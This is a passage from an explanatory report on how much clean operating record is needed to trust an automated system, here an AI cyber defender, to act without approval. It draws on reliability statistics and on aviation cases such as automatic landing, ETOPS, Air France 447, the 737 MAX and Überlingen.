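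The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse.

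In cyber defence, too, an organisation can learn within weeks how often its defender isolates a clean laptop, but it cannot learn from its own record how often the defender will disable every administrator at once. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that it is better to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The manufacturer's 600 clean days would only just reach that figure. An hourly limit on how many accounts the defender can disable would do more to prevent the worst case.

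### Adding evidence from before the record began

The 3/n rule uses only the defender's record. The defender's owners usually know more, since they have seen its tests and can read parts of its code. Bayesian statistics combines such prior knowledge with the record, but ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. People rarely have grounds for choosing one, and when the record contains few or no errors, an arbitrary choice can determine the result.

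Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is no worse than our design goal." Many priors fit that statement, and the method picks the one that gives the least support to the claim. If θ is the prior confidence, g the design goal and b the bound that the assessor wants to prove, then after n clean trials the confidence that the true rate is no worse than b is at least

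θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

This worst case assumes that a good system barely meets its goal and a bad one is barely worse than b, so a clean record does little to distinguish them.

The cars' design goal was to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. If we were 90% confident beforehand that they met this goal, 69 million clean miles would show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If we were only 10% confident, it would take 476 million miles, which is more than the RAND figure. The right-hand column below applies the same formula to a hypothetical AI defender with a design goal of 1 harmful error per million actions and a maximum acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000.

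| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean miles for the cars | Clean actions for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| No prior evidence (the 3/n rule) | 275 million | 29,960 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,550 |
| 10% | 476 million | 51,900 |

Good prior evidence therefore cuts the defender's 600 days to about 150. But an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no record at all, and a vendor or a hurried manager has an incentive to start there. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The equivalent in a defender is the short piece of code that enforces the hourly limit or blocks any action on administrators' accounts. An engineer can read that code and test every branch, so 90% confidence in it may be reasonable, but nobody can examine a language model's judgement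 in the same way.

### How a clean record can mislead

Even a long record, correctly analysed, can be a poor guide to the next month. The most obvious gap is that a record of the defender's actions leaves out the attacks it missed. A defender that contains six of ten intrusions without disrupting anything innocent has a perfect record of actions, even though it missed 40% of the attacks. The SOC can measure misses only against attacks it knows about, which are usually ones it has staged. If the defender catches all of 60 staged attacks, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 5% for attacks of that kind.

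A log that lumps the two kinds of error together can support a more optimistic conclusion than one that separates them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. They calculated how many clean decisions would restore 95% confidence after a single failure. The number is finite if the log shows only that a failure occurred, but no number is enough if the log also shows which kind it was and the assessor starts with the same limited assumptions. Those assumptions leave open the possibility that a good monitor might never fail in that particular way, so one such failure rules out a good monitor. This result is partly due to the method's extreme caution, and the number becomes finite again once the assessor can justify a minimum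 rate for each kind of error.

Successful interventions are hard to judge as well. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and nothing happens, the outcome does not show that it needed to brake. Similarly, after the defender isolates the clerk's laptop, nothing more happens on it, whether the defender stopped an intruder or only interrupted the clerk's work. To find out which it did, an analyst needs evidence from before the isolation, including a copy of the laptop's memory, and has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

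That analyst can also miss errors, because people who have agreed with the software two hundred times tend to agree the next time without looking closely. If reviewers notice only a share d of the harmful errors, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). If they catch one in five, it takes about 150,000 apparently clean actions to show a harmful-error rate below 1 in 10,000. The SOC can measure d by slipping known errors into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

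When most of a clean record comes from easy cases, the overall error rate can hide how little is known about the hard ones. Suppose an AI defender has taken 30,000 actions without an error, of which 29,900 blocked domains already on a list of malicious sites and 100 isolated servers. The full record suggests an error rate below 1 in 10,000. For server isolations alone, the upper bound is about 3%, which is the relevant figure when deciding whether to let the AI isolate servers without approval.

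The 3/n bound also applies only to the mix of events that produced the record, and an attacker can change that mix by deliberately provoking the defender. Suppose one rare pattern of activity makes the defender wrongly isolate the payment server. Ordinary traffic might not produce that pattern for years, but an attacker who knows it can trigger the error every time. Evidence about such attacks has to come from the tests with skilled attackers, because quiet days add almost none.

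### What restarts the count

A record applies only to a particular version of the software in a particular setting. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair is risky because it may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. If a vendor updates a defender every month and the defender takes 50 actions a day, each version collects about 1,500 actions before it is replaced. Under the strict view, its record can therefore never prove a failure rate below 0.2%.

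After an update, an assessor can carry over part of the old evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the conservative Bayesian method to a car that has driven 69 million clean miles and then receives an update. If the assessor were certain that the new version was no worse, the car would need no further driving. If the assessor is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80% certainty it needs about 170 million, far more than the 69 million that the first version needed from scratch. The invented defender with 7,550 clean actions would need about 2,060 more at 99% certainty and about 19,300 more at 80%.

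The 80% result looks absurd, since extra information should not make proof harder. The cause is that the method assumes the worst case, in which the old version's excellent record makes it more likely that the new one is worse. An assessor with separate grounds for confidence in the new version, such as fresh test results, would do better to start again than to rely on a weak claim that it is probably no worse than the old one.

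A clean record also counts for less after a change of setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving with unchanged software, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of more winter driving levelled off. When a vendor's AI defender is installed on a new network, the customer should likewise give its record at other companies some weight, but less than an equal record on the customer's own network.

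Defenders change in several ways, and most changes affect only some of what the record covers.

| Change | Count to restart | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New language model, or retraining of the old one | Every action that the model chooses | Tests of limits enforced outside the model |
| New instructions for the model | Every action they could affect, which is usually all of them | The same |
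| New detection rule | Actions that the rule triggers | Other actions, once a staged release shows that the rule does not disturb them |
| Higher threshold for acting | Missed attacks | Past actions that would still pass the new threshold |
| Lower threshold for acting | Wrong actions | Staged attacks that the defender already caught |
| New permission, such as isolating servers | That action, from zero | Other actions |
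| New login service or security tool | Whether commands work and people can reverse them | The defender's judgement of attacks, if its data are unchanged |
| New network or customer | Most of the record | A small part, as prior evidence |
| New layout for the analysts' screen | Reviewers' agreement, if it changes what they see | Everything else |

A new attack technique can also make a clean record less relevant, even when the software stays the same. If intruders begin to use stolen session tokens instead of passwords, the defender's record on password cases is little evidence of whether it will recognise the new attacks. The customer has to know when a change happens to keep control of the count. A contract can require the vendor to announce every change to models, rules and instructions, and to let the customer stay on one version long enough to collect evidence about it.

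### What deployed products publish

Commercial products have acted to contain attacks without human approval for several years, so their makers probably have records of far more than 30,000 actions. The makers publish small parts of these records, mostly as marketing.

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption combines alerts from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident, and is meant to act only when the combined evidence gives high confidence. It can disable a compromised account, or make other computers on the network refuse connections from a compromised device or user. Administrators can exclude individual accounts and groups of devices. However, signals from one vendor's products may share the same mistakes.

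Software from Darktrace, a British company, learns each device's usual pattern of connections. When a device departs from that pattern, the software can block the unusual connections while the ordinary ones continue. Blocks expire after a set time, and customers choose whether the software acts by itself or waits for a person to confirm. A narrow, temporary block limits the harm from a mistake, but a company that is moving offices or installing new software will produce a lot of unusual behaviour that isn't an attack.

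Microsoft's published figures mostly count successes. The company said in October 2023 that its containment of user accounts had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since August. That is a vendor's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and Microsoft gave no figure alongside it for accounts contained by mistake. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2024* says that the share of ransomware encounters that reached encryption had fallen threefold in two years, and partly credits automatic disruption. It also counted 2.75 times as many encounters as a year earlier. If many of the additional encounters were weak attempts that would have failed anyway, the share would have fallen without any improvement in defence.

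In February 2025, CrowdStrike claimed that its Charlotte AI software sorts real alerts from false ones with more than 98% accuracy, which it defined as agreement with its own expert analysts. Suppose 950 of 1,000 alerts are false. Software that dismissed every alert would agree with the analysts 95% of the time. Software that agreed 98% of the time could still have dismissed 20 of the 50 real attacks. The figure also covers only sorting, so it doesn't measure how often a containment disrupts someone's work. ReliaQuest's figure of four minutes for automated containment doesn't measure this either, since a wrong containment can be just as fast.

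These figures don't show that the products work badly. To judge whether a product can be used unsupervised, a buyer would need to know how many containments of each type it made, how many were wrong, how the vendor identified the wrong ones, how long they took to reverse, and how many customers and software versions the total covers. It would also help to know how many customers switched the feature off, because those who do so after a bad experience drop out of the record.

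There appears to be little independent evidence about wrongful containment on customers' networks. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, tests security products against imitations of known attackers, and in 2024 it added harmless activity to see which products raised false alarms. These exercises help compare how well products detect attacks, but a short exercise on a test network cannot produce the thousands of varied actions needed to demonstrate a low error rate. The experiments by Barnes and by Nyberg and colleagues counted wrongful containments, but in software that neither Microsoft nor Darktrace sells. Customers could fill the gap by pooling their records through an insurer or a regulator, provided they all counted errors the same way.

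### The fields of a usable record

Road research offers a model for such counting. In an American field trial of vehicle warning systems, described by Salako and Muhammad, instruments recorded data ten times a second alongside synchronised video. Analysts later used the recordings to separate valid alerts from false ones and to find alerts the system had missed. A defender's record needs equivalent data for every decision and for a sample of the events on which it took no action.

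| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Time, network and conditions | Shows which operating conditions the record covers |
| Version of the model, rules, instructions and settings | Shows where a count must restart |
| Evidence available at that moment, with the defender's score | Lets someone replay the decision and reconstruct what would have happened |
| Action proposed, action carried out and confirmed result | Reveals commands that the defender sent but that never took effect |
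| Target and its business function | Separates laptops from servers, and easy cases from hard ones |
| Approved, supervised, unsupervised or shadow mode | Prevents people's corrections from counting as the machine's successes |
| Later verdict: right action, wrong action, missed attack or right inaction | Keeps false positives and misses apart |
| Who gave the verdict, on what evidence, and whether they saw the defender's answer first | Shows how far to trust the verdict |
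| Harm done, systems affected and time until reversal | Supplies the real cost of a mistake for the threshold rule |
| Incident number and any shared cause | Stops 400 linked actions from counting as 400 independent ones |
| Source of the case: ordinary work, real attack or staged attack | Allows separate error rates for each |

The log also needs the total number of events behind each sample, since a sample of 200 ignored events means little unless readers know whether the SOC drew it from ten thousand or ten million. A vendor could publish these totals for each version and type of action without naming any customers.

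## How aviation came to trust autopilots and automatic landing

Aviation had to decide whether to trust automatic systems with short operating records long before cyber defence did. An airline might still not have completed enough safe landings to prove from its record alone that an automatic system was safe in fog. Regulators let automatic systems take over one task at a time. As the consequences of failure grew, regulators relied more on how engineers had built the system than on how many flights it had completed.

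### From level flight to landing in fog

In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew along the Seine near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked out on a wing. Gyroscopes sensed the tilt and moved the controls to level the aircraft. In 1933 Wiley Post flew alone around the world in under eight days with a Sperry autopilot that held his heading and kept the wings level, though he had to stop to have it repaired. Both men were supervising the equipment, and if it drifted at several thousand feet, the pilot had time to notice and take the controls.

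There is no such time during landing. By the late 1940s an autopilot could follow two radio beams towards a runway, one for direction and one for the angle of descent, but the beams were unreliable close to the ground, so the pilot had to take over at about 200 feet. Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit added cables on the ground to guide direction more accurately and a radio altimeter to measure height above the runway. In the last fifty feet or so, the system used this height to slow the descent, closed the throttles and pointed the aircraft along the runway. The unit made its first fully automatic landings in 1950.

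An airline first did this with passengers fifteen years later, in June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident touched down automatically at Heathrow. The weather was clear, and the pilots could see the runway and take over. The authorities cleared the Trident for moderately poor visibility in 1968, for landings in fog in 1972 and for thicker fog in 1975. Before each new clearance, the airline had already flown the same equipment in better visibility.

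Around 1960, Britain's airworthiness authority set a target for automatic landing of no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Landings by hand caused roughly one in a million. By the 3/n rule, proving that the system met the target would take 30 million landings without a fatal accident. The engineers therefore split the claim into how accurately a working system lands and how often the system stops working.

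Landing accuracy can be measured because every landing gives a result. European rules for all-weather landing required the average chance of touching down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway to be no more than one in a million. Suppose the average touchdown is at 450 metres, with a standard deviation of 80 metres. The 60-metre point is almost five standard deviations before the average, so if the distances follow a normal curve, the chance of landing short of it is about 1 in 1.8 million. With a standard deviation of 90 metres, the chance is about 1 in 135,000, which is too high to meet the rule. Manufacturers simulate large numbers of landings in varied winds and with imperfect guidance beams, then make real landings to check the simulation. The weak point is the assumption that the distances follow a normal curve, because nobody makes enough test landings to observe the rare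 short ones.

### What happens when part of the landing system fails

A system is fail-passive if a single failure leaves the aircraft steady and on course but ends the automatic landing. For example, two channels might each calculate the commands and compare results. If the results differ, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, so both channels disconnect and the pilot takes over, usually to climb away. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a failure. The Trident used three channels, so two that matched could override a third that differed. Other aircraft use two pairs of channels, and each pair disconnects if its two channels differ.

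The international categories set the weather limits for using this equipment. The decision height is the height at which a pilot who cannot see enough of the runway must abandon the landing. Runway visual range is the distance at which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's lights or markings. The table gives the traditional limits, although regulators have since merged some of the subdivisions.

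| Category | Decision height | Minimum visual range | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 550 m | The pilot sees the runway and lands by hand |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 m | The autopilot flies lower, and the pilot may land by hand |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | About 200 m | Automatic landing, fail-passive with a decision height of about 50 feet |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | About 50 m | Fail-operational landing, with automatic steering along the runway |

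A fail-passive system, which hands control to the pilot when it fails, is acceptable at 50 feet because the pilot can still see something and can still climb. With no decision height, the pilot may see nothing until the wheels are down and so be unable to land if the system fails.

A third channel can make automatic landing much more reliable, but failures with a shared cause limit the gain. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the critical part of the landing lasts 30 seconds. A given channel will fail during that time in about 1 landing in 1.2 million. If failures are independent, two of the three channels will fail in about 1 landing in 480 billion. But if just 1% of a channel's failures come from a cause that also disables the others, such as a shared software fault, the chance rises to 1 in 120 million. A shared failure is then about 4,000 times as likely as two independent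 failures, and adding a fourth channel would not prevent it.

Airlines also had to earn permission for these landings. Under the European rules of 2008, an airline new to them needed six months of Category I operations on the aircraft type before it could use Category II or IIIA, and six more months before it could use IIIB. It also had to complete at least 30 successful approaches and landings with the equipment to use a decision height of 50 feet or more, and at least 100 to use a lower one.

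The permission covers the airport as well as the aircraft. In fog, controllers keep other aircraft away from the antennas that transmit the beams. In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 made an automatic landing at Munich in better weather, when those precautions were not in force. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam, and the 777 ran off the runway. Nobody was hurt. German investigators found nothing broken in the landing system, which was being used outside the conditions that made it safe.

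### How severity sets the allowed probability

The 1965 landing needed its own rule, but regulators soon wanted a single scheme to cover every aircraft system. The current American version is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for large passenger aircraft. Manufacturers first classify each failure by its worst realistic effect, which determines how rare the failure must be.

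| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | The entertainment screens stop working | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied upon | About 1 in 10 million |
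| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one severe accident per 10 million flight hours from all system failures combined. Checking that total across every possible hazard was impractical, so they made a rough estimate that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

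Observing a failure rate this low in flight would take over a million years by Butler and Finelli's calculation, so manufacturers argue from the design that their systems meet it. They assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and require that no single failure be catastrophic. They add backups, separate them so that damage to one does not reach the other, and make failures visible to the crew. Analysts then use failure tables and fault trees to calculate the chance of the combinations of failures that could still be catastrophic.

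Whether a system meets the limit can depend on how often technicians check its backup for hidden failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a main channel and its backup to fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If both are known to be working at the start of each hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. Now suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing and technicians check it only every 1,000 hours. On average, 500 hours will have passed since the last check, so the chance that the backup has already failed is 0.5%. Multiplying this by the main channel's 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour gives 1 in 20 million, fifty times the limit.

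The FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that the failures are independent. Meeting the one-in-a-billion limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Because failure rates for components are rarely precise, a result within a factor of three of the limit can pass. The FAA does not think it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. A manufacturer may count on the crew to correct a failure only if the crew would have the information, time and ordinary skill to do it.

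Software doesn't wear out, and engineers have no accepted way to calculate how often a design error will cause harm. The industry's standards assign each piece of software a level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, engineers must do more to trace each line of code to a requirement and test it. These rules control how carefully people write the software but don't measure how often it fails.

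The flight record still serves as a check after approval in this scheme. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record supports the method as a whole, including the engineers' judgement, but does not confirm any particular one-in-a-billion estimate.

### How twin-engine aircraft were allowed to cross oceans

Regulators did let airlines fly twin-engine aircraft farther from airports once engines had a measured record of reliability. From 1953, American airlines could not normally fly these aircraft more than 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, from a suitable airport. The piston engines of the time failed often enough to justify this limit. Jet engines were far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA let the airline TWA fly Boeing 767s up to 90 minutes away, and later 120. In 1988 it made approvals of up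 to 180 minutes possible. These rules became known as ETOPS.

The main measure was the rate of engine shutdowns in flight, averaged over twelve months across all aircraft of that type with that engine. For approval to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, the rate had to be about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours, with improvements planned. For 180 minutes, it had to be about 0.02. Under the early guidance, the aircraft and engine were also expected to have accumulated 250,000 engine hours in service. An airline normally needed a year's experience with them before approval for 120 minutes, and a year of flying at that limit before approval for 180.

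Arithmetic explains why the limits tightened. If each engine shuts down r times an hour, a twin loses its first engine at a rate of 2r an hour. If the diversion to an airport lasts T hours, the chance that the second engine stops on the way is about r × T. The risk of losing both engines is therefore about

2 × r² × T

per flight hour. Going from two hours to three multiplies the risk by 1.5, but reducing the shutdown rate from 0.05 to 0.02 divides it by 6.25. A twin with permission for 180 minutes is therefore about four times less likely to lose both engines than one that only just qualified for 120. In the worst case the result is still 2.4 in a billion per hour, above the limit for catastrophic failures. Real aircraft spend only part of a flight at the maximum distance, though, and crews shut down many engines as a precaution when the engine could have kept running.

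Boeing did not want to wait two years with its 777. It designed the aircraft for long overwater flights from the start and ran engines and whole systems through thousands of simulated flights. Before the first passenger flight in 1995, the FAA approved the 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. The European authorities, given the same tests, allowed 120 minutes at first and wanted a year of service before extending the limit. The regulators disagreed about how far tests can replace a service record, and the 777's good record since then does not show whether tests would be enough for the next aircraft.

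Regulators can also reduce the permission. In the United States, an airline whose own shutdown rate rises above a set level must report its investigation and any corrections to the FAA within 30 days. In April 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140. Compressor blades in these engines could crack if the engine ran for a long time at high thrust, as it must after the other engine stops. One engine's failure therefore made the other's more likely, so the r² in the formula no longer held. The aircraft kept flying, on routes closer to airports, while Rolls-Royce redesigned the blades.

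### Systems that act when the pilot cannot

Pilots supervise an ordinary autopilot, even in fog. Two newer systems are for when the pilot may be unconscious or has not noticed the danger.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground while looking at a target. Others black out in hard turns and cannot respond to warnings. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in service with the US Air Force since 2014, continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes the controls, levels the wings, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

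Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that intervened early would interfere constantly and pilots would turn it off. The system's developers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. They measured how long pilots would wait before pulling out of dives towards the ground. Pilots almost always acted while more than about a second and a half remained, so an intervention after that point rarely interrupts anything they meant to do. At 500 knots, the aircraft covers almost 390 metres in that time. The system also saves fewer aircraft than one that intervened earlier might, because an error in the map or an unusually heavy load could use up the margin.

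In May 2016 a student over Arizona blacked out in a tight turn and his F-16 dived. The jet's automatic recovery system pulled it out while his instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft. These claims are stronger than most counts of prevented harm, because the flight recorder shows a descending aircraft with a second or two left before impact and no movement of the stick. A full judgement of the system would also need the number of needless pull-ups, which these claims do not include.

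Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, built a system called Autoland that can land a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on the runway, weather, terrain and remaining fuel, uses a recorded voice to tell air traffic control what it is doing, lands and stops the engines. The FAA first approved it in 2020. According to King Air Magazine, it won that year's Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, as the first certified system of its kind.

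Autoland's first reported use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Two pilots were flying a 1984 King Air B200, without passengers, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can make a person unconscious within minutes. Autoland activated by itself, and the FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with nobody hurt. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that an owner had added the system that February.

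Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system engaged because the flying conditions were complex. In this report's terms, Autoland started without approval and then landed the aircraft under supervision. The landing is good evidence that the system's parts work together outside a test, but one success is compatible with almost any failure rate. The case for approving Autoland never depended on a record of such landings. When the only pilot is unconscious, the alternative is a crash, so even an imperfect landing system can be a large improvement. The harder requirement was that Autoland should not take over from a pilot who is well, or that the pilot should be able to switch it off immediately if it does.

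### Air France 447: control returned in confusion

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris passed through high cloud over the Atlantic, and ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The measurements disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which is when the wings lose most of their lift. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

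The French investigators found that the airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute. The aircraft would have stayed safe if the crew had held its attitude and thrust, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required, but neither co-pilot named the problem or began the procedure. They had practised it only at low altitude and had no recent training in flying by hand at cruising altitude. The stall warning made matters worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

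It was reasonable for the autopilot to hand over control without airspeed data, but it did so when the instruments were least reliable and the crew least ready. People who must take over when a machine loses its data need to practise doing so without that data.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumed rescue that failed

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s with a new program called MCAS. When the nose seemed too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s.

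MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow. On the Lion Air aircraft that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, and MCAS reacted to a false reading that indicated an implausibly steep climb. Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 in the original design. This limit did little to restrict the total movement, because if the pilot corrected an activation, MCAS waited five seconds and acted again. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times before he handed over to the first officer, who corrected it less, and they lost control.

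Boeing could let MCAS rely on a single sensor only because it rated a false activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. It expected pilots to notice the unwanted movement and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this movement in a simulator without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off false warnings about speed and height. A committee of the House of Representatives later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

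Another crew had made the correction the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them to deal with it by switching off the tail's motor. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the tail by hand, and MCAS acted again after the power came back. Regulators grounded the aircraft type for about twenty months. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot move the tail further than the pilot can counter with the control column.

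Before a manufacturer rates a failure as less severe because a person will correct it, someone should test how that person responds with every alarm the failure would set off. The FAA's 2024 guidance moves in this direction. As Congress instructed, it puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and manufacturers must also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all.

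### Überlingen: two instructions that disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at the same height over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with other aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

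The German investigators found that the controller was alone at two workstations, with his main telephone lines and part of his conflict warning system out of service for maintenance. He did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, because it did not send them to the ground. International documents left doubt about whether a TCAS instruction or a controller's took priority, and the Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision.

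TCAS works only if both crews follow it, so one pilot can defeat it by making a choice that is sensible on its own. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. If a person and a machine can both issue instructions in an emergency, everyone involved has to know beforehand which to follow.

### Machine learning in aircraft in 2025 and 2026

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, already uses logic that machine learning helped to produce. Engineers wrote TCAS's rules around particular encounters, while ACAS X relies on weighted models of risk, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Regulators have been much slower to approve neural networks in the cockpit, mainly because the usual evidence about software does not apply well to them.

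Engineers can trace each requirement of a conventional program to the code that carries it out, but a neural network may hold thousands of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a written requirement. Testers of conventional software also check that their tests have exercised every part of the code. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve full coverage of a neural network, because every input passes through all its neurons to some degree. The FAA adds that failure mode and effects analysis is difficult because it may be impossible to identify the network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

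The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI stays fixed once it is in service, and each new version goes through safety assurance again. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although the detailed methods for showing compliance are not. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so nobody can approve each version, and the FAA treats it as a research topic. The FAA wants to start with functions where a failure does little harm and to decide case by case what evidence is needed.

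Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, took one of the first such cases to the FAA. Its small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. The function is at level D, which covers failures with minor effects. Collins described the conditions in which the network would operate, how it had collected the training data and how the network had performed in tests, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress that the network had to meet all the usual standards for its level. The case is a useful precedent for the kind of evidence required, but because the network only makes recommendations, it is a very distant precedent for a machine that acts.

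The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of AI in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Level 0 AI processes information without interacting directly with a user, level 1 assists people, level 2 decides or acts under human oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time. The agency also says that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions.

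EASA's proposals for AI have expanded faster than what it allows in aircraft. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and it planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026 it published a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and level 3, including operations where the human user is absent. It explores what evidence such systems would need but does not permit any airline to use one. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that, as of September 2025, EASA would at first accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples, and would exclude machine learning from components at levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

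The two regulators also take part in developing a joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The first edition, planned for mid-2026, goes no higher than level C. The FAA is concerned that the standard concentrates on how developers build a network, when regulators need evidence about how the finished network behaves, such as its expected error and how much its output changes after a small change in the input. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies behind the standard, state in slides that the first edition also leaves out information security and human factors. Manufacturers will therefore need other evidence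 that an attacker cannot mislead the network and that pilots can recognise when it is wrong.

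## How surgical robots and implanted devices are allowed to act

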